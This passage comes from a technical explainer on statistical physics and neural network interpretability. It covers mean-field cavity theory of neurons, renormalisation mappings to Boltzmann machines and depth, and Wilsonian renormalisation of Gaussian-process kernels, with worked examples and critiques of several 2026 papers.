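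Now single out one neuron, with weights a and w, and write f₀ for the output without it. The full output is f₀ + (1/N)aφ(w·x). Putting this into NβL gives three terms:

1. Nβ times the average of (f₀ − y)², which does not involve the chosen neuron.
2. 2β times the average of (f₀ − y)aφ(w·x), which does, and does not shrink as N grows.
3. β/N times the average of a²φ(w·x)², which becomes negligible when N is large.

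Only the second term matters for this neuron. With 10,000 neurons that each contribute about 1 to the sum, one neuron moves the output by about 0.0001. The random fluctuation of the whole average is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times larger, so replacing f₀ with f makes no practical difference. The neuron's probability is therefore

P(a, w) ∝ (prior probability of a and w) × exp(−2β × average of (f(x) − y(x))aφ(w·x)),

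and the loop closes because f must be the average output of neurons drawn from this same distribution:

f(x) = average of aφ(w·x) over P.

The first equation gives higher probability to neurons that reduce the remaining error. If β = 5 and the average product of a neuron's output with the error y − f is 0.2, the neuron's probability becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times its prior probability. The second equation gives the error that remains after the probabilities of all the neurons have changed in this way.

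The equations can be solved exactly in a simple example where φ always equals 1, the prior for a is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is 1. Under the first equation, a is then Gaussian with mean 2β(1 − f). The second requires f to equal that mean, so f = 2β/(1 + 2β), which is 0.909 for β = 5. No other value is consistent. If f were 0.5, for example, the large remaining error would push the neurons' average to 5. At the solution, individual neurons still vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, but the average of 10,000 of them is predictable to within about 0.01.

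The factor 1/N in the output is essential because it makes the distribution of neurons change to suit the task. With 10,000 neurons, changing the output by 1 requires a useful shift of 1 in each neuron's contribution. If the sum were divided by √N, which is 100, a shift of only 0.01 would be enough, so the neurons could fit the data while staying almost exactly where they started. In the limit of infinite width, training the √N version is like learning with a fixed kernel, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. The neurons' weights barely change, so the network learns no new features.

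Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the loop on a network with two input numbers and a nonlinear function that levels off at both ends. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so they could plot it as a point in a plane. After ordinary joint training, the points formed a clover-leaf shape rather than the round Gaussian cloud of a random network. They then trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each from its own random start and using only the difference between the target and the trained network's output. Together these neurons formed the same clover leaf, and the network built from them had a loss very similar to the original's. When the researchers used the wrong background, one closer to a fixed-kernel network, the separately trained neurons didn't match it.

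The tiny example shows how neurons trained on a leftover error can reproduce the whole output, which surprised one reader. The leftover error is only 0.091, but the data are weighted strongly enough (2β = 10) to produce an average response of 0.909. The experiment demonstrates this self-consistency well, though in a very easy case. The comparison was mostly visual, and Vaintrob and Greenspan point out that networks with one hidden layer have unusually simple equations.

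They point to modular addition as a stronger success. The task is to add two numbers as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers had already found that networks can solve it with trigonometric functions. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel then used mean-field equations to derive the full statistical distribution of the neurons in a network with one hidden layer. The equations produced the trigonometric solution without the researchers building it in. The theory also predicted the fraction of the data at which the network switches from memorising examples to solving the general problem, and this matched experiments. Their network learned by the Bayesian rule, with a different loss from the original study.

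Mean-field reasoning fails badly when each part interacts with only a few others. In the chain of spins, suppose each spin responds to the average m of its two neighbours. Self-consistency then requires m = tanh(2Km), which at K = 1 has the solution m = 0.96, meaning the spins are almost all aligned. The exact value is 0, because the chain is disordered at any temperature above zero. Vaintrob and Greenspan accept that self-consistency alone can't describe the Ising model. They argue that neural networks are better suited to it because every neuron in a layer typically connects to every neuron in the next, so each responds to a sum over thousands of others.

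The cavity method also differs from a circuit search in that its foreground neuron is typical, one of thousands that are statistically alike, and removing it changes almost nothing, whereas a circuit search picks out neurons whose removal changes a lot. For the theory to fulfil Vaintrob's original hope, the foreground would have to be a few exceptional neurons or features and the background everything else, as with the impurities near an electron. The clover-leaf experiment doesn't test that kind of division.

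### What mean-field theory can express

In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) prove that, for one class of networks, a theory of typical neurons can describe an algorithm in which different neurons do different jobs. These networks take lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, as inputs. They have a fixed number of layers, and the last layer averages over its neurons as in the equation above.

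They measure a target's difficulty by its reduced entropy, s. If a wide network's weights are drawn at random from the prior, the probability that it matches the target to a given accuracy shrinks like e^(−Ns), where N is the width. In the tiny example, the chance that N random neurons average at least 0.909 is roughly e^(−0.41N), so s is 0.41. Because s is the negative log of the probability divided by N, it doesn't depend on the width of a wide network, much as the temperature of water doesn't depend on how much of it there is.

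The main theorem says that for any family of targets, the following are equivalent:

- an infinitely wide network learns the target from a polynomial number of examples
- a network of polynomial width learns it from a polynomial number of examples
- some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with negligible error
- the target's reduced entropy is polynomial.

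"Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of d. For d = 50, the cube of d is 125,000, while the number of possible inputs, 2⁵⁰, is about a million billion. A parity is whether the number of −1s among certain chosen coordinates of the input is odd or even. A small network can compute a parity, but fixed-kernel networks need more than polynomially many examples to learn one.

One half of the proof makes a small network wide by copying each neuron many times, with slight variations. The copies have to stay close to the originals in only a few directions and can be random in all the others, so the reduced entropy stays polynomial. The neurons in the wide network are drawn independently from a distribution with many clusters, one for each original neuron's role, so a theory of independent neurons can describe parts that work together.

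The other half shrinks a very wide network and includes a proved split between foreground and background. For each hidden layer, Vaintrob and Hänni take the kernel that compares how the neurons respond to two inputs, and split it into modes, its independent patterns of variation over the inputs. The strengths of the modes add up to at most 1, so at most 100 modes lie above a cutoff of λ₀ = 0.01. They call these modes active and the rest lazy. They keep a sample of neurons that reproduces the active modes. In the lazy modes, they replace each neuron's actual values with fresh random noise from the prior. This changes a neuron's average output by at most c√λ₀, where c measures how sensitive the loss is to the lazy modes. Lowering the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces √λ₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 but raises the maximum number of active modes from 100 to 10,000.

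The noise can't be left out, because at this scaling its effect is as large as the permitted error. With the noise included, the small network agrees with the infinite one to within a chosen tolerance on every input at once, not just on average. Mean ablation has no such bound. But the active modes are patterns over all possible inputs, and the theorem doesn't show that any of them corresponds to a circuit for one behaviour or means anything to a person.

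The result also has little bearing on today's deep networks. The powers in the bounds grow with the number of layers. As an invented example, if the required width were d raised to the number of layers, d = 50 would require a width of 125,000 for 3 layers and more than 10²⁰ for 12. The inputs are random signs rather than text, and the nonlinear function has to be bounded, which ReLU isn't. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that ordinary training finds the Bayesian solution or that their constants are practical.

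Vaintrob leads the learning-theory team of PIRAMID, a research division that Principles of Intelligence launched in 2026 to apply statistical physics to interpretability. PIRAMID describes the preprint as an argument that Bayesian mean-field theory is "complexity complete", meaning that it captures the overall bias of finite networks towards some functions over others. That summary is fair, but the theorem is about which functions networks learn. Interpretability is mainly concerned with how networks compute them, and two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms.

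### When neurons are scarce

Another reader of the mean-field series objected that the cavity method seems to need far more neurons than the task requires, whereas real networks are thought to be short of space and pack many features into few neurons. The reader wondered whether the theory would have to assume many circuits like the clover leaf running in parallel on the same neurons.

Vaintrob gave two answers. The first was that fewer spare neurons are needed than it seems. The network's output on any one test input is a single number, averaged over the neurons, and averages converge quickly. The neurons therefore don't have to fill the high-dimensional space they are sampled from, which would take exponentially many. With N neurons the error is about log(N)/√N on almost all inputs, or about 0.09 for 10,000 neurons. The hard part is proving that a suitable distribution exists and is well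 behaved enough to sample from. The preprint relies on earlier work for the distribution's existence and, for its class of networks, proves bounds that keep it well behaved.

In the second answer, which concerned superposition itself, Vaintrob treated the overlapping features as separate mean-field theories that affect one another through interference, which acts on each of them like an extra penalty on large weights. Vaintrob conceded that when the hidden layer is narrow, the usual mean-field setting no longer applies and the background changes heavily, and claimed only that the heuristic picture survives.

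The evidence for this picture comes from a toy network that Vaintrob and collaborators trained to clean up noisy inputs. Only two or three of 3,072 possible features were present in each input, and the hidden layer had 1,024 neurons, so the network had to use superposition. In a comparison network with enough neurons for every feature, the trained weights took only a few exact values. With superposition, the weights formed clusters around similar values, with irregular scatter. The features can't all avoid interfering with one another, so the network settles into one of many nearly equally good arrangements, whose irregularities act on each weight like frozen random noise. Vaintrob's theory predicts that this noise is Gaussian. The central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the two outer ones had additional structure, perhaps because the network was small. A random background was therefore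 a good but incomplete first description of interference in this network. Vaintrob also chose the network's nonlinear function and loss to make the theory easier, and a version with more standard choices gave messier clusters that this theory doesn't cover.

Real circuits may pose a different problem, because some of them depend on a few particular neurons. Yao and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement has only 18. An average over 18 equal contributions fluctuates by about 1/√18, or 24%, and each neuron accounts for about 6% of the average, so these neurons are too few to treat as interchangeable samples. They could still be the discrete foreground in Vaintrob's original division, with the remaining thousands as the averaged background, but the equations for a typical neuron cannot supply that foreground. PIRAMID says it is developing a mean-field model that tracks how neurons vary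 together and whether a representation is spread out or concentrated in a few of them.

Its other teams are working on finding and checking the foreground. One uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, which compares inputs by how similarly they would change the network's weights in training. In small networks trained on modular addition, the strongest modes of this kernel matched the trigonometric features of the known solution. Ablating the corresponding directions in the weights reduced accuracy far more than ablating random directions of the same size. In Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, the modes matched separately defined grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the activations did. Another team generates artificial data with a known hierarchy of hidden variables, some of which affect large groups of examples and others only small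 ones. This data would be a natural test for a localisation theorem, because the researchers know the structure that the theorem would have to assume.

The most direct test on PIRAMID's list is circuit reconstruction. The researchers would train a network to carry out a known computation, such as a small logic circuit, and then try to recover the gates and the connections between them from mean-field summaries. PIRAMID has planned this test but not reported a result. Success would show that the averaged description captures how the network computes the function as well as which function it computes, at least for computations simple enough to write down in advance.

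## Do the layers of a network carry out a renormalisation?

If a network implicitly renormalises its input as it runs, its layers are the obvious place to look for this. An image classifier that turns a million pixels into one label must discard almost all the information in the image. If each layer discards a little, depth could play the role in a network that length scale plays in the renormalisation of a magnet.

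But a layer must do more than lose detail to count as a renormalisation step. As in the chain of spins, the step must have a rule for integrating out variables, a definite set of averages that it preserves, and new couplings. Scaling by depth must also mean more than that one layer comes after another.

### A mapping onto Boltzmann machines

The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) traces one of the earliest links between renormalisation and neural networks to a method that turned a tensor network, a compact description of many quantum particles, into a learning algorithm. This tensor network was arranged in levels of scale. The most influential link came from Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014).

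Their networks are restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to generate data and not to classify it. Such a machine has a layer of visible spins v, which hold the data (the black and white pixels of an image, for example), and a layer of hidden spins h. Every visible spin interacts with every hidden spin, and spins in the same layer don't interact. The energy of an arrangement is

E(v, h) = Σ bⱼhⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σ cᵢvᵢ,

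and its probability is p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h))/𝒵, where 𝒵 is the sum of the weights e^(−E) over all arrangements. Adding up p(v, h) over the hidden spins gives p(v), the machine's own distribution over data. Training adjusts b, w and c to bring p(v) close to the true distribution P(v). To make a deep network, researchers stack these machines, so that the hidden spins of one become the data for the next.

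The physics half of the mapping is a scheme of Leo Kadanoff's called variational renormalisation. Write the true distribution as P(v) = e^(−H(v))/Z, where H contains the couplings between the original spins. The physicist introduces a smaller set of new spins h, ties them to the old ones through a function T(v, h), and integrates out the old ones:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v, h) − H(v)).

H′ contains the new couplings. The choice of T determines what the new spins stand for. In decimation each new spin copies one surviving old spin, and in Kadanoff's block-spin method each new spin follows the majority of a small block. The step is exact if T satisfies the trace condition,

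Σₕ e^(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v.

Then e^T is the probability of h given v, and adding the new spins leaves the distribution of the old ones untouched.

Mehta and Schwab connect the two halves by setting

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h).

With this choice T − H is just −E, so e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(−E(v, h)), which is 𝒵 times the machine's distribution over its hidden spins. The hidden layer therefore has exactly the couplings that the renormalisation step produces. It takes two lines to see when the step is exact:

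Σₕ e^(T(v, h)) = e^(H(v)) Σₕ e^(−E(v, h)) = e^(H(v)) 𝒵 p(v)

= (𝒵/Z) × p(v)/P(v).

This can equal 1 for every v only if p(v) is proportional to P(v), and proportional probability distributions are equal. Conversely, if p = P, the expression reduces to 𝒵/Z, and adding a suitable constant to E makes this 1 without changing any probability. So the coarse-graining is exact precisely when the machine reproduces the data distribution.

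Mehta and Schwab give two examples. For the one-dimensional chain, they built the network by hand. Each layer has half as many spins as the one before, and the weights between successive layers are the successive couplings of the decimated chain (1.00, 0.66, 0.35 and so on, if K starts at 1). For the square grid, they trained a stack of machines with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins on samples at K = 0.408, slightly on the disordered side of the critical point. Each hidden spin came to depend on a compact block of spins in the layer below, and the blocks grew with depth, although the architecture did not specify which spins were neighbours. The 25 top spins were enough to reconstruct the rough layout of a sample.

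The blocks are striking, but the network could have formed them without carrying out a renormalisation. Training included a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and the most strongly correlated spins in a magnet are close together, so almost any compression with few connections per hidden spin would probably group neighbours.

The exactness result is also limited because it constrains p(v) but not what the hidden spins represent. Mehta and Schwab note that the argument holds for any Boltzmann machine, including those whose visible spins interact directly. For example, the visible spins could have the same couplings as the data while the hidden spins are fair coin flips, independent of the visible ones. This machine reproduces the data perfectly and satisfies the trace condition, but its "coarse" description contains no information about the magnet. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng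 (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, likewise constructed examples that satisfy the 2014 equations but perform no renormalisation.

### The objection and the reply

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) began the published dispute with a different objection, that a transformation can preserve the free energy and still get the distribution wrong. In the smallest case of their counterexample, one visible spin is up or down with equal probability. Each state has weight 1, so Z = 2. A hidden spin is then added, and each arrangement of the two spins has weight 0.75 if the visible spin is up and 0.25 if it is down. The four weights still add up to 2, so the free energy hasn't changed, but the visible spin is now up 75% of the time.

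In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016), Schwab and Mehta agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough and said they had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on the trace condition, which implies an unchanged free energy but does not follow from it. The counterexample violates this condition, because Σₕ e^(T(v, h)) is 1.5 when the visible spin is up and 0.5 when it is down. The 2014 paper included an equation in which the two conditions were equivalent, which Schwab and Mehta called a typo.

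The reply is right about the algebra, but real machines never reproduce their data exactly, and the two procedures approximate in different ways. Kadanoff's method minimises the gap in free energy, while training a Boltzmann machine minimises the relative entropy between the data and the machine's distribution, as Mehta and Schwab point out. The mapping equates the two procedures only in the ideal case, so it doesn't show that a machine trained in practice carries out the renormalisation a physicist would.

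Lin and colleagues' second objection, which matters more and which the reply explicitly left aside, is that renormalisation makes little sense until someone has chosen which quantities to preserve. In their example, someone who wants to know whether touching a liquid will burn a finger needs its temperature, and the positions of its molecules are noise. No one makes this choice for a Boltzmann machine, which is trained to match every statistic of the data, large-scale or not. On this view, renormalisation resembles supervised learning, where the task determines what counts as signal.

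They also describe a case where a layer could carry out a genuine renormalisation step. Suppose images are random fields whose distribution depends on a few strengths, y₀ for the squared brightness, y₁ for the squared slope, y₂ for the squared curvature and so on. Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels, with the appropriate rescaling, keeps the form of the distribution and multiplies each yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With 2 × 2 blocks, y₀ grows fourfold at each step, y₁ stays the same and y₂ falls to a quarter. After three steps y₂ is 1/64 of its starting value, so a classifier that tells such images apart by their large-scale appearance can ignore it. A layer can easily compute block averages, but one would still have to show that training makes it do so.

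### Asking for the large-scale variables directly

De Mello Koch and colleagues tested trained machines on the two-dimensional Ising model. They used correlations between spins at different distances to compare the patterns a machine generates with the configurations renormalisation gives. The two agreed very well on the largest scales but differed on smaller ones, and the temperature also flowed differently under the two. The agreement is evidence of a resemblance, though a machine that had only learned to imitate its training data might show it too.

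A sharper test needs a system whose large-scale variables are very different from its small-scale ones. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) used the dimer model, which consists of all the ways to lay dominoes on a grid so that every grid point is the end of exactly one domino. A mathematical mapping shows that the right coarse variables resemble a local electric field, which measures how the dominoes line up. Ordinary Boltzmann machines found patterns orthogonal to the correct ones. Koch-Janusz and Ringel conclude that such machines "do not generally perform RG".

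Their own method builds the physicist's goal into the training. It divides the system into a small region V, a buffer zone around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. The hidden spins H summarise V, and training chooses them to maximise the mutual information

I(H : E) = Σ P(H, E) log [P(H, E) / (P(H)P(E))],

which measures how much knowing H reveals about E. The buffer keeps correlations between immediate neighbours from dominating the result.

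An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary training. A region contains four spins, and a single hidden spin must summarise them. Three of the four always agree with one another but are unrelated to anything outside the region, while the fourth agrees with a distant spin 90% of the time. A machine trained to reproduce the region does best by recording the shared value of the three matching spins, since that describes all three at once. That value carries no information about the environment, while the fourth spin carries about 0.53 bits, so the mutual-information method records the fourth.

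Koch-Janusz and Ringel ran nearly this test. They added pairs of strongly coupled spins to the dimer model as noise, and their network gave those spins weights of zero while still finding the electric fields. On the Ising model, with one hidden spin for each 2 × 2 block, the network gave all four spins equal weight, which is Kadanoff's block spin. They then repeated the step up to four times on a 128 × 128 grid, retraining at each scale. Samples that started below the critical temperature flowed towards order, and those that started above it flowed towards disorder. From this flow, they estimated the critical temperature to within 1% and the exponent for the growth of the correlation length as 1.0 ± 0.15, where the exact value is 1.

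A neural network can carry out renormalisation if its training objective rewards it, but most objectives don't. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are trained on reconstruction, as Boltzmann machines are, so they may devote features to strong local patterns that later layers don't use. Applying the mutual-information method to a language model's activations would require a definition of "far away", and the later layers are one candidate for this distant environment.

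### The flow through random layers

Depth can also act as a scale in a more limited sense that doesn't involve removing neurons. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2022 book by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida based on research with Boris Hanin, follows the statistics of a network with random weights from one layer to the next. Roberts and Yaida call this "representation group flow", a pun on "renormalisation group flow" in physics.

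In a ReLU network with n neurons per layer, the input z to a neuron is the sum of n terms, each a random weight times the output of a neuron in the previous layer. The weights have mean zero and variance C/n. ReLU sets the negative half of the z values to zero, which halves the average of z². The next layer's average is n × (C/n) × half the old average, so each layer multiplies the average of z² by C/2.

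| C | Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

The squared size of the gradient changes by the same factor per layer in the backward pass. At C = 1.8, a 50-layer network barely passes its input forward, and its first layers receive almost no training signal. At C = 2.2, the activations and gradients both grow until training becomes unstable. C = 2 is a critical point in the physics sense, since the effect of any departure from it grows with depth, and it is the standard choice for ReLU networks. For tanh, a function that levels off at both ends, the critical value is C = 1, where the squared activation falls slowly, in proportion to one over the depth. The book sorts activation functions into universality classes by this behaviour.

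Further couplings appear when the width n is finite. The squared activation in any one random network differs from the average, and for ReLU each layer adds about 5/n to the relative variance. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 50 layers, the relative variance is about 0.25, so the squared activation typically deviates from the average by about 50%, even at C = 2. The simple theory therefore becomes less reliable as the ratio of depth to width grows.

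Kevin Grosvenor and Ro Jefferson reached similar conclusions in *The edge of chaos* (2021) by building a quantum field theory for a class of random networks. To leading order, it is a mean-field theory, with a critical point at which two slightly different inputs neither merge nor drift apart as they pass through the layers. Away from that point, a correlation length, measured in layers, sets how far information about the input can travel, and so how deep a network can be and still train. They calculate corrections to this length as a series in depth divided by width, and the mathematics closely matches that of a well-studied model of magnets.

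This analysis derives its couplings and critical point, and it explains why some initialisations train and others fail, but it does not explain what a network learns. The calculation for C is the same for a network that will classify X-rays and one that will translate French, because the weights are random and the data enter only through a few averages. Erdmenger and colleagues found a related limitation. The relative entropy between layers of a random network rose and levelled off with depth, much as it does for a decimated chain of spins, but it did not depend on whether the network was at its critical point. A flow for the learned function needs another construction, over the modes of a kernel, which the next section describes.

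### Trained networks in the 2026 papers

Several papers from 2026 try to extend the idea to trained networks. The most mathematical is *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (Gong and Xia, 2026), on fully connected networks. Gong and Xia take data whose probability depends only on the distance from the origin, through parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on. They describe the network's last hidden layer by a distribution of the same form with its own parameters. According to their theorem, these parameters approach the fixed points of θ under renormalisation as training finishes.

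The theorem assumes that the fixed points exist and that the correlations of the network's output stay invariant through training in the way the renormalisation equations require. The second assumption contains much of the conclusion. The theorem uses training time as the scale, so it doesn't describe what one layer does to the next. The paper also reports no measurements on trained networks. In earlier work by the same authors on the one-dimensional Ising chain, the corresponding coupling went to zero. Every chain ends at that fixed point, so reaching it doesn't seem to amount to extracting the main features of the data.

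In *Latent Object Permanence*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) derive a simple contraction result for transformers. If every layer in some range multiplies the size of certain directions of the residual stream by at most q, with q below 1, the variance in those directions shrinks by a factor of q² or smaller per layer, down to a floor set by noise. With q = 0.9, at most about 1.5% of the original variance is left after 20 layers. This is correct for irrelevant directions, but Alpay and Kilictas assume the shrinking and don't establish it for the models they study.

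The paper measures how far an activation is concentrated in a few coordinates. In a model with 30 billion parameters, this score jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 at around 42% of the depth, and in one with 11 billion it jumped from 0.63 to 0.81, while small models never reached 0.75. The paper describes this as a phase transition from "liquid" to "solid". The jump may well reflect something real about these models, but the score depends on the choice of axes, and a few unusually large coordinates would raise it. The paper has no couplings that change from layer to layer and no measured exponents, so "renormalisation group" and "phase transition" are mostly names for the pattern.

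In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained a residual network of six MLP blocks, without attention, to fill in blanked-out tokens in simple synthetic sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, and each token depended only on the one before. Correlations between tokens fade with distance, with a correlation length of about 1.2 tokens in one data set and about 6.7 in the other. At each layer they measured the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the activations use.

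With short correlations the effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the last layer, an 8.4-fold compression. With long correlations it did not fall. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards what is irrelevant to prediction and keeps what is relevant. Their set-up doesn't support this reading. Without attention, the network processes each token alone, and a blanked-out token is always the same vector of zeros, so the best it can do is to give the overall token frequencies every time. They acknowledge that the ranks can't reflect any use of context. The loss also counts only the blanked-out positions, which means that training never scores what the network does with a visible token, yet they measured the ranks on visible tokens. The compression must be a by-product of learning a constant answer. (The choice of measurement matters as well. When they first averaged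 over each sequence, the long-correlation network appeared to compress 6.5-fold.)

Their follow-up, *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026), adds one attention head to each block and derives a prediction. Suppose the MLP blocks have a fixed point x*, an activation that a block leaves unchanged. With attention added, the block moves x* by some amount a + b. To first order the new fixed point is displaced by

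δ = −M⁻¹(a + b),

where M describes how the block's movement changes as the activation changes. In one dimension, if a + b = 0.1 and M = −0.5, the fixed point shifts by 0.2, and a small disturbance halves at each layer because 1 + M = 0.5. Haggi-Mani and Rish call a direction irrelevant if disturbances along it shrink and relevant if they grow. This is the standard stability analysis of any repeated operation. It treats depth as the repetition of one block, whereas each trained block has its own weights.

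The measurements roughly fit the classification. When correlations were short, the transformer reached the same loss as the network without attention. When they were long, it did better. Its effective rank also rose above the input dimension at the first layer, and the first attention head changed the representation more than four times as much as any later one. The decay rates of disturbances varied 5.4-fold depending on which pattern in the data they followed, compared with 1.3-fold without attention. Much of this would be expected even without renormalisation, since attention can help only when other tokens carry information about the missing one.

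Haggi-Mani and Rish don't claim universality, which would require separately trained networks to share the same fixed-point structure. A trained network has one set of weights, so different inputs are different starting points under one flow, and their convergence shows stability. They also report that the long-correlation results are consistent with M becoming nearly singular, where δ grows without limit and the formula no longer applies. In the one-dimensional example, M = −0.01 would give a shift of 10 from the same a + b. The derivation therefore covers only the case where attention changes little, which excludes the case where it matters.

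## Can renormalisation be derived for what a network learns?

Treating depth as scale has not yet produced a derived flow of couplings in a trained network, but using ease of learning as the scale has worked better. Any function a network might learn is a sum of standard patterns over its inputs. Limited training data determines the strengths of some patterns and leaves others almost undetermined. Physicists can rank the patterns by how easily the network learns them, integrate out those the data can't determine, and calculate how this changes the rest. They have completed this calculation for very wide networks, where the mathematics is simplest.

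### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

In a wide network with random weights, each neuron's input is a sum of many small independent random terms, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) apply this fact layer by layer in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*. As the width grows, the network's outputs on any group of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which means the network approaches a Gaussian process. Transformers also approach a Gaussian process as the number of attention heads grows.

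If a network's output f is a Gaussian process with mean zero, its kernel K(x, x′), the average of f(x)f(x′) over the random weights, describes it completely. For a network with one hidden layer, an S-shaped activation function and inputs of a standard length, K is 0.46 when the two inputs are identical, 0.22 when their correlation is 0.5 and 0 when they are uncorrelated.

With the √N scaling, the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed during training. If training also includes random noise and runs for long enough, it samples networks from the Bayesian posterior. The trained network's outputs then follow the original Gaussian process, conditioned on the data.

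### Which patterns the data can settle

The patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions, or modes. Mode k is a function φₖ that satisfies

average over x′ of K(x, x′)φₖ(x′) = λₖφₖ(x),

where the average runs over the distribution of inputs, and the number λₖ is the mode's eigenvalue. The modes are uncorrelated with one another, and each has an average square of 1. A random network's function is the sum f₁φ₁(x) + f₂φ₂(x) + …, in which each strength fₖ is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance λₖ. The eigenvalue therefore measures how strongly networks of this kind tend to express a pattern before they have seen any data. The target function y is a similar sum, with strengths yₖ.

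The ridge, σ², is the variance of the noise that the learner assumes in each training answer. A larger ridge makes the network fit its examples more loosely. With n examples, the data measure fₖ with an error of variance about σ²/n. Before training, the best guess for fₖ was 0, with a variance of λₖ. Bayesian learning combines the two estimates and gives the more certain one more weight, so the average learned strength is

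λₖ / (λₖ + σ²/n) × yₖ.

The network learns half of a mode's strength in the target when the mode's eigenvalue equals σ²/n, 91% when the eigenvalue is ten times larger, and 9% when it is ten times smaller. The ratio σ²/n is therefore the threshold between learnable and unlearnable modes.

This formula treats each mode separately, which is accurate when n and σ² are both large. With few examples, a rapidly varying pattern can look like a slowly varying one at the training inputs. The unlearnable modes then disturb the learnable ones, and the formula leaves out this effect.

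### Unlearnable modes become noise

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, calculated the disturbance by integrating out the unlearnable modes. At any one training input, let a be the error from the modes that the physicist keeps and u the contribution of the discarded ones. The probability of a network includes a factor exp[−(a + u)²/2σ²] for each example. If u is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance c, then

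average over u of exp[−(a + u)²/2σ²] = constant × exp[−a²/2(σ² + c)].

The factor keeps its form, but the ridge has grown from σ² to σ² + c. The full derivation has to do more, because the same discarded strengths affect every training input and the result has to hold on average over training sets. It has four steps:

1. Treat the value of each discarded φₖ at a random input as a Gaussian variable that is independent of the kept modes. Averaging over these values adds to the ridge the sum of (fₖ − yₖ)² over the discarded modes.
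2. Set yₖ to zero in the discarded modes. This leaves the average prediction for the kept modes unchanged, because that prediction is proportional to the target.
3. Discard only a thin shell of modes at a time, with eigenvalues that add up to much less than the ridge. The sum of fₖ² over the shell can then be replaced by its average, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.
4. Repeat with the new ridge.

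After any number of steps,

new ridge = σ² + sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

The ridge is the only coupling that changes during the flow, while the kept eigenvalues and the number of examples, n, stay the same. The flow should stop at the first learnable mode, where the next eigenvalue reaches the new ridge divided by n.

Take eigenvalues λₖ = 1/k², a ridge of 0.1 and 10 examples. The original threshold is 0.1/10 = 0.01, which is exactly the eigenvalue of the tenth mode, so ten modes seem learnable. Integrating out modes from the weak end changes the answer:

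| Modes kept | Ridge | Threshold (ridge ÷ 10) | Eigenvalue of the weakest kept mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.100 | 0.010 | – |
| 20 | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.195 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.218 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.233 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.254 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

The tenth mode falls below the threshold once the modes beyond it have raised the ridge, and so do the ninth, eighth and seventh. The flow stops with six modes left. The fraction of the strongest mode that the network learns falls only from 99% to 98%, but the fraction of the sixth falls from 74% to 52%.

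Mean ablation would wrongly leave the ridge at 0.1, because each discarded strength averages to zero and replacing it with its average would delete the mode. The extra 0.154 comes entirely from the variance of these strengths, like the coupling that decimation creates between two spins when it removes the one between them.

The example meets the thin-shell condition reasonably well. The largest mode removed, the seventh, has an eigenvalue that is 9% of the ridge at that stage. The sharp cutoff is cruder. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues compare their result with an older theory in which a mode does not have to be wholly in or wholly out. There the effective ridge R solves

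R = σ² + sum over all modes of λₖR/(R + nλₖ),

so each mode adds the variance that learning leaves in it. For the example, R is 0.39 and only five modes are learnable. The gap arises because the six kept modes still disturb one another, which the sharp cutoff leaves for a later stage of the calculation. Applying the older formula to just those six modes, with their new ridge of 0.254, gives 0.42. The reduced problem is therefore a good stand-in for the full one, although a ridge of 0.254 is not the final answer.

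The same flow explains how the error falls as the data grow. If the eigenvalues are again 1/k² and the target's squared strengths fall in the same way, the rate depends on the original ridge. When that ridge is large, the number of learnable modes grows like √n and the remaining error falls like 1/√n. When it is zero, the discarded modes supply the only ridge, which is about 1/k when k modes remain. The threshold is then 1/(kn), which equals the eigenvalue 1/k² at k = n, so the error falls like 1/n. A hundred times more data therefore reduces the error tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The 1/n rate agrees with one that other researchers had derived by a different method. However, the extra ridge in this case is about as large as the error, and Howard, Jefferson and colleagues expect their approximation to give only the right order of magnitude under those conditions.

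### When the discarded modes are not Gaussian

The result doesn't change if the discarded modes are non-Gaussian, as long as they are independent of the kept ones. Their higher cumulants contribute only at second order in the shell's variance, and these contributions vanish as the shells get thinner.

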